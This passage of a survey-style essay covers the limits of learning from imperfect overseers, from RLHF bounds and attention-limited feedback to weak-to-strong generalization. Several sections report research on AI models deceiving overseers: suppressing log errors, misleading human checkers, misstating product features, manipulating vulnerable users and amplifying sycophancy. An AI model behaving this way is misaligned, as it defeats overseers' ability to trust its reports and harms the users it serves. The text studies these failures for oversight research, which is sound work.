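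The second term estimates how much the AI's bias distorts the first. If m is the share of pairs on which the AI and people disagree, the final policy's shortfall is at most of order √(v/N) + √(vm/n), where v measures how varied the possible policies are. At m = 0.1, a thousand human labels are about as useful as 10,000 would be on their own, provided that N is much larger than 10,000.

The guarantee depends heavily on the human labels, which it treats as the truth, so it corrects the AI's disagreements with people rather than its errors as such. It also needs coverage, meaning that the human-labeled pairs must include every kind of output in the AI-labeled set. DDPO gives more weight to human-labeled pairs that are rarer in the human set than in the AI set. Errors in these weights add a term to the bound, and no weight can make up for a kind of report that people have never labeled. A second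 method, DIPO, doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model and is less sensitive to errors in the weights, but it also needs coverage.

As with other fixed datasets, coverage is hard to maintain as the learner improves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a related problem when developers compare models, where a correction that fits one model's outputs may fit another's less well.

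Xia and colleagues tested random errors, not systematic bias. They reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, a small model trained with DDPO beat its initial version 93% of the time. The figure was 84% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 96% for DPO on entirely correct labels. Another language model supplied the "human" labels for this task. Random reversals are the easiest errors to correct for, since a developer who knows the rate can correct for them without any human labels.

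A real AI overseer may well make some of the same errors as people. If it and the director both prefer the loan report that leaves out the fraud, their labels agree, so the estimated bias on that pair is zero.

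## Differences the overseer cannot see

Mistakes that every overseer misses will probably become more common as the learner outgrows its overseers. Two calculations show what happens to the guarantees at the limit of what the overseer can judge. Neither has been published, but both follow from earlier results in a few lines.

### Corrections up to a ceiling

Suppose the best possible report is always worth U*, but the director can improve reports only up to a ceiling c. If a draft is worth u < c, the director raises its value by α(c − u), where α is a fixed fraction. The director returns drafts worth c or more unchanged.

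The α-informative condition requires a gain of α(U* − u). For a draft below the ceiling, the slack is therefore

α(U* − u) − α(c − u) = α(U* − c)

For a draft above the ceiling, the gain is zero and the slack is α(U* − u), which is smaller than α(U* − c). The average slack is thus at most α(U* − c). The improvement bound divides it by α, which gives

average regret ≤ (U* − c) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

The learner's average utility is then at least c minus a term that shrinks over time. The theorem guarantees that the learner will get close to the overseer's level, but not that it will exceed that level. If U* = 1, c = 0.7, α = 0.5, and R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, the bound on average regret is 0.34 after 10,000 rounds and 0.304 after a million, and it never falls below 0.3.

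A better proof for the same algorithm couldn't remove that 0.3. Suppose the learner's first report is worth exactly 0.7. The director returns it unchanged, so the learner's weights don't change. Each time the same request comes again, the learner writes the same report and loses another 0.3.

The director may also damage reports that are above the ceiling, for example by deleting a correct warning about fraud because it seems alarmist. If such edits lower utility by h per round, averaged over all rounds, they add h/α to the bound. They may become more common as the learner improves, as they did in the CoRLL experiments when the overseer had to correct even drafts it couldn't improve.

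### Comparisons above the ceiling

Suppose the director chooses between reports instead of correcting them. Reports P and Q are the two best answers to a request, and one is better than the other by g. Both are above the director's ceiling and look equally good to the director, who picks each one half the time. P is the better report in one possible world and Q in another.

The learner receives the same choices in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Let p be the share of its answers that are P, and q the share that are Q. Its average regret is at least (1 − p)g if P is better and at least (1 − q)g if Q is better. Since p + q can't exceed 1, these bounds add up to at least g. So average regret is at least g/2 in at least one world, however many comparisons the learner collects.

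This result doesn't hold for weak regret, which is zero for a learner that always shows P next to Q, because the pair always includes the better report. But the director still has to guess which report is better, and so loses g/2 on average.

The argument fails if some structure links the two reports to cases the director can judge. For example, if P and Q differ only in how accurate their arithmetic is, and the director has consistently preferred accurate arithmetic in simpler reports, the learner can rule out one of the worlds.

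### Close calls and hidden differences

Real ceilings are rarely this sharp. A director might notice a missing fraud warning occasionally, or only on a second reading. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes such an overseer by the formula

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is A's lead in utility as the overseer would see it after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β (unrelated to the penalty strength in RLHF) describes how much of that lead affects the choice. The default η is the overseer's leaning towards A for other reasons, such as its format or its position on the screen. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair. With β = 1 and η = 0, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0, the choices carry no information about which option is better, as in the example of P and Q.

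The formula simplifies a result from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of the information it requires. β is 1 divided by that cost.

A comparison can be hard because the options are close or because the difference between them is hidden. Suppose two reports differ only in punctuation, so Δ = 0.1, and the director reads both carefully, so β = 1. The better report wins 52.5% of the time. In another pair, report A exposes a fraud that report B misses, so Δ = 5. The director would need hours of checking to see this, so β is only 0.02. Report A also wins 52.5% of the time. A reward model that assumes Bradley–Terry gives the better report the same tiny lead in both cases.

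### Right majorities, wrong ranking

If attention is equally low for every pair and there are no defaults, all the estimated utilities shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same. But the order can be wrong when attention varies between pairs.

Xing's example has three options, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose they are loan reports. A is the best, but its unfamiliar layout makes it hard for the director to compare with anything. B and C share a layout, which makes C's mistakes easy to spot. There are no defaults.

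| Pair | True lead | β | How often the better report wins | How often it wins according to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The director prefers the better report in every pair more than half the time. But if developers compare each pair equally often and fit the Bradley–Terry model, it gives A a utility of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. B ranks first because the director chooses it over C so often. More choices would only make the developers more certain of this wrong ranking.

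Developers can check for this problem by adding up the log-odds around a cycle. Xing proved that a single set of utilities can fit the choices exactly if and only if the sum is zero for every cycle. In the example, the log-odds of A over B are 0.4, the log-odds of B over C are 2, and the log-odds of C over A are −0.4. They add up to 2, so no set of utilities fits exactly.

A method that looks for a Condorcet winner would pick the right report here, because A beats both others. That works only if the majorities are right, and a strong enough default can reverse them.

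Passing the cycle test doesn't prove that the utilities are correct, either. If the director favors concise reports by an amount that depends only on how concise each one is, the log-odds still add up to zero around every cycle, and the fitted utilities include the bias.

### What more choices cannot settle

Suppose report A beats report B 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.4. A could be better by 0.4 with β = 1, better by 4 with β = 0.1, or worse by 1 with β = 1 if the director leans towards its format by 1.4. Xing proved that if the defaults can take any value, every set of utilities fits the choices perfectly. If there are no defaults, the choices show which report in each pair is better, but not by how much. Using a larger reward model would not remove this ambiguity.

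Even if the learner knows β and there are no defaults, it learns slowly when attention is low. Finding out which of two options is better takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) choices, where δ is the size of the true difference, and this number grows without limit as β approaches zero. For δ = 0.5, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises 1/(β²δ²) from 4 to 400. To be right 95% of the time, the learner needs at least 13 choices when β = 1 and about 1,300 when β = 0.1.

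Xing concludes that better oversight has to raise β on the comparisons that matter. Asking more people to make the same hurried choice is a poor substitute.

Xing also suggests recording how long people take to decide, based on an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, compared with 0.035 bits for the response time. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

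But in this task the larger differences were also easier to see. A director who overlooks a fraud might take as long to choose as they would between two equally good reports, so response times may not distinguish hidden differences from small ones.

### A test on Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Cycles that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model, chance alone produced 2.5% on average, and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

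The votes therefore don't fit a single score per model, although the misfit is small. The evidence also depends on how Xing treats ties, and it weakened to p = 0.06 when a tie counted as half a win for each model.

Limited attention is only one possible cause. The votes come from many people on many questions, and people who are each consistent can produce cycles as a group, as the bank's credit committee did. Xing acknowledges this and describes the result as consistent with the attention model, not as unique evidence for it.

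### Overseers who see only part of what happened

In Xing's model, the hidden differences are given in advance, but a learner can also create them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an overseer who sees only part of what an AI system did. The overseer forms a belief about the rest and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, using expected utility under that belief. With unlimited data, ordinary RLHF finds the policy that looks best to this overseer.

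If that policy isn't truly the best one, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, Lang and colleagues proved that the chosen policy has at least one of two faults relative to the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the overseer overestimates the policy by more on average, and it looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification* means that the overseer underestimates the policy by less, but it is worse. The learner has given up some real value to make its work look good.

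The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the overseer sees. The proof uses the fact that apparent utility minus true utility equals the overestimate minus the underestimate. The policy that RLHF finds looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so its difference between apparent and true utility must be larger. The RLHF policy must therefore have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best policy.

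Suppose the best policy's reports are worth 0.9 but look worth 0.7 to the director, who misses some of their findings. Another policy's reports are worth 0.6 but look worth 0.8, because they conceal what the learner failed to check. RLHF picks the second policy. It has both faults, because compared with the best policy, the director's overestimate rises from 0 to 0.2 and the underestimate falls from 0.2 to 0.

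A more suspicious overseer doesn't necessarily help. Lang and colleagues describe an AI agent that installs software while the overseer reads only the log. If the overseer trusts a log without error messages, the agent learns to suppress errors in the log. In another example, successful installations leave no message by default. An overseer who distrusts silence then teaches the agent to fill the log with unnecessary detail.

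Developers who know exactly what the overseer believes can partly correct for those beliefs. The overseer's choices then determine utility up to an additive constant and an "ambiguity", meaning the changes to utility that would never affect the overseer's expectations. In four small simulated cases, a learner with the correct model of the overseer's beliefs found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

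*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs by a list of features, because nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Suppose a report's true features are 1 for exposing a fraud and 0.5 for readability, but the director believes they are 0 and 0.5. A developer who knows this can conclude that the director's low opinion of the report doesn't depend on how much the director values exposing fraud. If the director recognises and values a fraud finding in a simpler report, the developer can work out what such findings are worth and credit the first report for its fraud finding.

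The ambiguity disappears if the overseer's beliefs vary enough across the cases shown to separate the value of every feature. A director who never believes a report exposes a fraud wouldn't meet this condition. The developer also needs to know which reports actually expose one, and this may be the hardest part. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to represent what the overseer believes, but haven't tested this.

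### Training models to satisfy people who cannot check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training can make wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had 3 minutes to check each answer or 10 minutes to check each program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. With one of the reward models for the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

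A later ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. During training, the learner saw only a small part of most stories, and for 86–88% of the questions this wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model saw none of the story. The learner had little chance of being right, so it could raise its reward only by sounding right. The researchers then gave the full story to both the learner and the reward model, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training in the one setting they tested. They didn't repeat the study with people.

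Neither version tests a learner more capable than its overseer, because the learner never has the full story when the overseer lacks it. Both lacked it in the original training, and both had it in the corrected training.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The learner is a shopping assistant that has a full description of each product, while the customer, played by a larger language model, initially sees at most the price. Training the assistant on the customer's opinion at the end of the conversation raised satisfaction but led to worse purchases. With one of the models, the average purchase left the customer worse off than buying nothing.

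Liang, Hu and colleagues studied such an assistant in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). The table shows how often it told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The description doesn't mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

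The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. They concluded that its claims had become less closely tied to what it knew, though it hadn't become much more confused about the products.

As a remedy, *RLHS* delays the feedback until the customer has seen the outcome of the purchase, which a language model can simulate. Someone who wanted an 8K television and finds that the one they bought isn't 8K will no longer reward the assistant for saying it was. With delayed feedback, satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose together. Participants in an online study also made better choices with the resulting assistant and were more satisfied.

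Feedback given in hindsight helps when the outcome reveals what the overseer missed. If the simulation relies on the assistant's own claims about the product, it will repeat the assistant's mistakes. The bank could wait to see whether the shipping company repays its loan, but a fraud might take years to discover, and a company can repay one loan while deceiving its lenders.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even in runs where only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

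### How optimization amplifies agreement

Overseers may also favour answers that agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how this affects the trained model, using the usual formula for the penalized policy, which multiplies an answer's probability by e^(reward/penalty strength). Training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common if and only if this multiplier is higher on average for the agreeing answers than for the others.

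A comparison of average rewards can therefore be misleading. Suppose the director wrongly believes that the shipping company owns its ships. Before training, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the director the other 70%. Every correction has a learned reward of 1. Agreeing answers have a reward of 0, except for the most flattering 5% of them, which have a reward of 4. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.2, but training has the following effect:

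| Penalty strength | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| No training | 30% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 90% |

Light training reduces agreement, but stronger training makes it very common. A developer who checked only the lightly trained model would think the problem was solved.

If the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training changes its rate of agreement little, because there are few such answers to amplify. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement and that this predicted how the model's behaviour changed. They also derived the smallest change to the reward that keeps agreement from increasing, which is a penalty on agreeing answers.

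### Persuasive answers

A capable learner may be able to win people over even if nobody trained it to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Compared with a neutral conversation, elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

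The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they were restricted to human speed and message length, this fell to about 12, and they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were largely unable to tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

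These people were giving opinions on policy, not acting as overseers. A change of mind about policy isn't necessarily a mistake, and someone whose job is to find errors might be harder to convince. But an overseer reading a long report full of claims has the same difficulty checking them. The director could limit each report to the number of claims the bank can verify, though this would also leave out useful information.

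Among people the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help training, because overseers usually give their feedback right after reading.

### Which theorems rule out such influence

A misleading report can lead the overseer to prefer it to a better one, and it can also change how the overseer judges later reports. The theorems treat these two effects differently.

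Many of the guarantees still hold in some form if the report affects only the current choice. Suppose thorough-sounding reports always look 0.3 better than they are. The director's choices may still fit a fixed utility function, and if the learner can represent it, SI-CDB and GINOP will find the reports that *look* best. The preference perceptron's bound includes any harm from misguided corrections as slack. Di and colleagues' theorem covers the errors that misleading reports cause, but only up to a limited total.

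The guarantees are harder to extend to a model that has a lasting influence on its overseer's preferences. The dueling bandit theorems with a fixed utility function, and the RLHF theorems of Zhu et al. and Wu et al., assume that each of the overseer's choices depends only on the request and the two options. Tsuchiya et al. and Lu et al. let preferences change over time, but not in response to the learner's choices. Shapira et al. treat the learned reward as fixed while the model trains on it.

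Lang and colleagues assume that the overseer has no memory. They also leave out AI systems that tell the overseer how their work went. The learner often does this in a loan report by listing the checks it made.

Cheng and colleagues allow errors that depend on the past, but only if those errors shrink over time. A learner that is becoming more persuasive would probably make them grow.

Suppose the learner's reports gradually convince the director that fraud warnings are alarmist. The director then rejects reports with such warnings, and the learner stops including the warnings. The learner's regret could be close to zero when measured by the director's new standard.

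## When a learner surpasses the judgments it was trained on

A learner can do better than its overseer's judgments if it finds a pattern in the cases the overseer judges well and applies it to the cases the overseer judges badly. Suppose the overseer reliably prefers accurate arithmetic in two-page reports, but can't follow the arithmetic in 200-page reports and chooses between them at random. The random choices average out, so the learner can apply what it learned from the short reports and write long ones with accurate arithmetic.

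Surpassing the director is harder if the director is consistently wrong about long reports, for example by always preferring the one with more charts. The pattern that best fits all the choices is then "accuracy in short reports, charts in long ones", and a learner that learns this pattern has only learned to predict the director. To do better than the director, the learner has to judge all reports by accuracy, although this fits the choices less well.

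### Small models teaching large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human overseer. Work on the subject usually calls the overseer the teacher and the learner the student. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples.
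2. Train a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 70%, and a copy of the large model trained on correct answers scores 80%, then the model trained on the small model's labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

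| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10% |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), adds that the large model could solve even hard problems that the small one had failed. But results were worst on preferences, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

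The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires correct answers. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, partly fixed the problem. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or not at all when the two models were close in size.

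*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that a gap persisted in early work of this kind and tries to close it by learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

### Errors the student cannot represent

A student that could represent any function and had unlimited data would copy its teacher exactly. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student gains when it can't:

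student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Both errors are average squared differences from the true score. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's.

Suppose a small model scores loan reports, and a report's true score is twice its accuracy. The small model weights accuracy correctly, but it adds one point per unit of length and, because of a quirk from its training, two points per unit for mentions of certain ports. Suppose also that the three features are uncorrelated, each with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The small model's mean squared error is then 1² + 2² = 5.

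The student has features for accuracy and length but none for ports, so the closest it can get to the small model's scores is twice the accuracy plus the length. Its misfit is 2² = 4 and its error is 1² = 1, which equals the small model's error of 5 minus the misfit of 4. The student loses the small model's quirk about ports but keeps its bias towards length.

The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. Treat each scoring function as a point, with the average squared difference as the squared distance between points. Let W be the teacher, F the true function, and S the student, which is the closest point to W among all the functions the student can represent. The theorem assumes that F is one of these functions and that they form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. The student could therefore move from S a little way towards F and still be in the set. If the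 angle at S between W and F were less than 90°, a small enough move would bring the student closer to W, which is impossible because S is already the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, so

(distance from W to F)² ≥ (distance from W to S)² + (distance from S to F)²

which is the theorem.

The set is convex if training adjusts only the last layer of a neural network, but usually not if it adjusts the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also covers non-convex sets by letting the student mix k of its functions, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

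If the student can only get within a squared distance ε of the true function, the bound gains a term of order √ε. With n labels instead of unlimited data, the bound gains terms of order 1/n^(1/4), so making those terms ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

In this theory, the student improves on its teacher because it can't represent some of the teacher's errors. If it had a feature for ports, it would copy the small model exactly, with a misfit of 0 and an error of 5. A learner far more capable than people can probably represent most human biases very well, so the theorem guarantees little or no improvement. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This may be because limited training favours patterns the model has already learned over the teacher's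 errors, an effect that Charikar and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover.

### What pretraining and restraint can add

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses three other ways for a student to beat its teacher. One of them doesn't require a better student. A teacher may have overfitted by reading too much into a few examples, which ridge regression limits by penalising large weights. If the teacher's penalty was too small, a student with its own penalty can shrink away some of the noise in the teacher's labels. A small enough penalty always works if the student has more examples than features. With fewer examples than features, the student can beat the teacher only under a further condition and with a penalty in a certain range. The student can't beat the teacher this way if the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best value.

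Pretraining can help a student beat even a perfectly tuned teacher. A student that has learned from pretraining which combination of features tends to matter can penalize that combination less. In simulations with 500 features, such a student beat the teacher at some penalty strengths if the combination it penalized less was close enough to the true one, but never if the two were only weakly related.

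The student can also combine its own knowledge with the teacher's. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes both reasoning and vocabulary. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, while vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the language. The teacher has learned only the vocabulary. A student that can already reason picks up the vocabulary from the teacher's labels in a single training step and keeps its ability to reason, though much more training on those labels could make it lose that ability. Their theorem covers which skills the student's internal features represent, not how accurate its answers are.

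This is the most hopeful model for a learner more capable than its overseer. The director would only have to convey what the bank wants, and the learner would supply the financial analysis.

### The most accurate teacher may not be the best

A more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student, because the student drops some of its teacher's errors and keeps others. Suppose another small model ignores ports but adds two points per unit of length. Its error is 4, which is lower than that of the small model with the quirk about ports. But the student keeps all of this error, so it ends up with an error of 4 instead of 1.

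In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) proved a general version for several teachers and any student whose output depends linearly on its labels. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Developers who weight teachers by accuracy may almost ignore one whose large errors the student would have dropped.

More unlabeled examples don't show which errors the student will drop. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds. Each teacher and student gives the same outputs in both, but training on a certain teacher's labels makes the student's squared error 3 lower than the teacher's in one world and 1 higher in the other. In the loan example, the misfit of 4 is likewise an improvement only because the ports are irrelevant. If mentions of those ports were a real sign of fraud, the student would have dropped something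 true, and the misfit would still be 4.

A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose between teachers. With m teachers and n correct labels, the loss from choosing badly shrinks in proportion to (m − 1)/n, however many features the student has. But nobody at the bank can supply correct labels for reports above the director's ceiling. The theory also covers only squared error and linear students, and Li and Cai tested it only on simulated data.

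### Learning from two poor answers

All these teachers label examples, like an overseer who gives scores or answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested "better, not best" feedback more directly in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that a learner can improve from comparisons between a better and a worse answer, even when both are worse than its own.

They took an existing set of comparisons and removed every answer written by a model about as good as the learner or better. They then trained two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, either to imitate the better answer in each pair or, using DPO, to prefer it to the worse one. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, knowledge and programming.

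| Training | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitate the better answer | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefer the better answer to the worse one | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating weak answers made the models worse, while preferring those same answers to weaker ones made them slightly better.

In another test, the larger model learned to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, so it never trained on anything better than it could already write. Its score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when the preferences were reversed.

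The gains were much larger for a model that had not had preference training. Tülu 3 is an openly documented recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Its preference data came from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with answers from two Qwen models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labeled the larger model's answer as better. The learner's score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o's judgments matched only about 80% of these labels, so the learner seems to have improved despite many doubtful ones.

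The larger Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as the learner, but scored 63.1 on competition mathematics, where the learner scored 31.2. Part of the gain may therefore be ordinary learning from better answers. A fairer test is grade-school mathematics with answers from two small Llama models, the better of which scored 75.7. The learner scored 76.0 before training and 81.5 after.

Correct preferences don't always help, though. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, training a learner to prefer one model's answers to the other's. Up to a point, the learner improved more when the two answers differed more in quality. But it got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model. This training made both answers less likely, and the researchers suspect that it moved the learner away from good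 behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than the learner's own.

### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A model here is a list of weights, and it answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. If the inputs are normally distributed with no favoured direction, accuracy depends only on the angle between the model's weights and the true ones. An angle of 0° is perfect, and 90° is no better than a coin toss. On average, each training step moves the learner's weights in the direction

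(better teacher's weights) − (worse teacher's weights)

with both lists scaled to length 1. Each teacher's weights are a mixture of truth and error, and the better teacher's contain more truth. Subtracting one from the other therefore leaves some truth, plus errors from both. Some training in this direction makes the learner more accurate if

(a_better − a_worse) × (1 − a_learner²) > a_learner × overlap

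where each a is the cosine of a model's angle to the truth. The overlap measures how far the leftover errors point the same way as the learner's own errors. With thousands of features, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the overlap is close to zero. For a learner with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers meet the condition if there are more than 2,000 features.

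The condition gets harder to meet as the learner improves, because 1 − a_learner² shrinks. By the same formula, a learner with 95% accuracy needs about 480,000 features.

The guarantee also depends on stopping at the right time. If all the errors are at right angles, the learner with 80% accuracy can reach only 80.2%. With far too much training, its weights point along the difference between the two teachers, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, below either teacher's. The theorem therefore explains how weak comparisons can help a strong learner, but it doesn't explain gains as large as those with Tülu 3.

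### Overshooting

Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far a learner can go beyond its data. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with two or three bold section headings, then counted the headings in its own answers.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three | 4.4 |
| Prefer three to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two to three | 1.1 |
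| Prefer one answer with three to another with three | 6.1 |

After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model turned almost every word into a heading. The experiment defined utility as the number of headings, so the training greatly increased measured utility. But someone who prefers three headings to two is unlikely to want 81. A utility function that peaks at four headings also ranks three above two, so no number of comparisons between two and three headings could distinguish it from one that keeps rising.

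Benchmarks of mathematics or knowledge can't show this problem, because an answer can't be too correct. It can arise with any quality that is good only up to a point, such as caution in a loan report. Developers can correct some of the excess by collecting comparisons of the learner's new outputs. This would work for excessive headings, which anyone can see, but not for an excess the overseer doesn't notice.

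### When the requests change

Surpassing an overseer depends on patterns carrying over from one kind of case to another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reward models, using three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In each run, a teacher with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from the original labels in one dataset, then labeled more examples from it to train a student with 8 billion parameters. They tested both models on that dataset and on the other two about the same quality.

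The results varied widely. A Llama student trained on the UltraFeedback dataset beat its teacher by 1.7 percentage points on that dataset and 5.8 on another helpfulness dataset, but only 0.6 on the third. A Qwen student trained on a different helpfulness dataset was 3.1 points worse than its teacher on that dataset and about equal to it on the others.

Students with ordinary training scored, on average, 1.0 point below the ceiling set by correct labels when tested on the dataset they had trained on, and 6.4 points below it on other datasets. Only 1.15 of those 6.4 points came from the teacher's weak labels, and the other 5.2 remained even when the student trained on the original labels. A bank might therefore give its AI system perfect feedback on shipping loans and still find that it had learned the wrong lessons for farm loans.

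Le and colleagues reduced the loss from weak labels to 0.2 points by penalizing changes to the student's internal representations of the answers, so that it kept more of what it learned in pretraining, but the 5.2 points remained. The datasets differ in their questions, their style and the instructions given to raters, so the study doesn't show which difference matters most. If the raters wanted different things, no single reward model could agree with all of them.

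### Known answers and values no one can check

All of these experiments on language models measured success against answers the researchers already had. Burns and colleagues had correct labels, Geng and colleagues used benchmarks, and Le and colleagues used the preferences recorded in existing datasets, one of which came from AI feedback. There is good evidence that weak feedback can bring out abilities a model already has, at least on tasks with a known answer. None tested whether a learner comes to value something its overseers can't recognise, such as a correct fraud finding that looks to them like a false alarm.

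Tests on preference data come closest to this case, but they treat whatever the rater chose as correct. A student that matched these labels perfectly would repeat every mistake the raters made.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results might be too optimistic about models that surpass people. First, their large models were trained on a great deal of human writing, including good solutions to the kinds of task in the tests, so the small teacher mainly had to indicate which task to do. A model with superhuman abilities would have few or no examples of superhuman work to learn from. Second, such a model would have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think, which could make human errors easier to imitate than the small model's errors were.

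Geng and colleagues suggest that comparisons of human-level answers might help train models beyond human level, but they leave this to future work. Their theorem would apply only if the two answers differed in the quality that matters and the overseers' errors were mostly unrelated to the learner's.

### Teachers and students with the same blind spots

Unrelated errors may be hard to find when the overseers are AI models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that. It also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

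The researchers repeated Burns and colleagues' experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. The student improved much more on tasks where its mistakes differed from the teacher's (the correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's improvement was −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

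Some of the improvement came from what the teachers knew. Before training, the students averaged 75.1% and the teachers 79.2%, because the teachers had already trained on the tasks. After training, the students reached 82.5%. Goel and colleagues also trained copies of the students on correct answers. On questions that the teacher got right and these copies got wrong, the students trained by the teacher were right 42% of the time. These "weak" teachers were smaller than their students but knew things the students didn't, and a teacher without such knowledge would help less.

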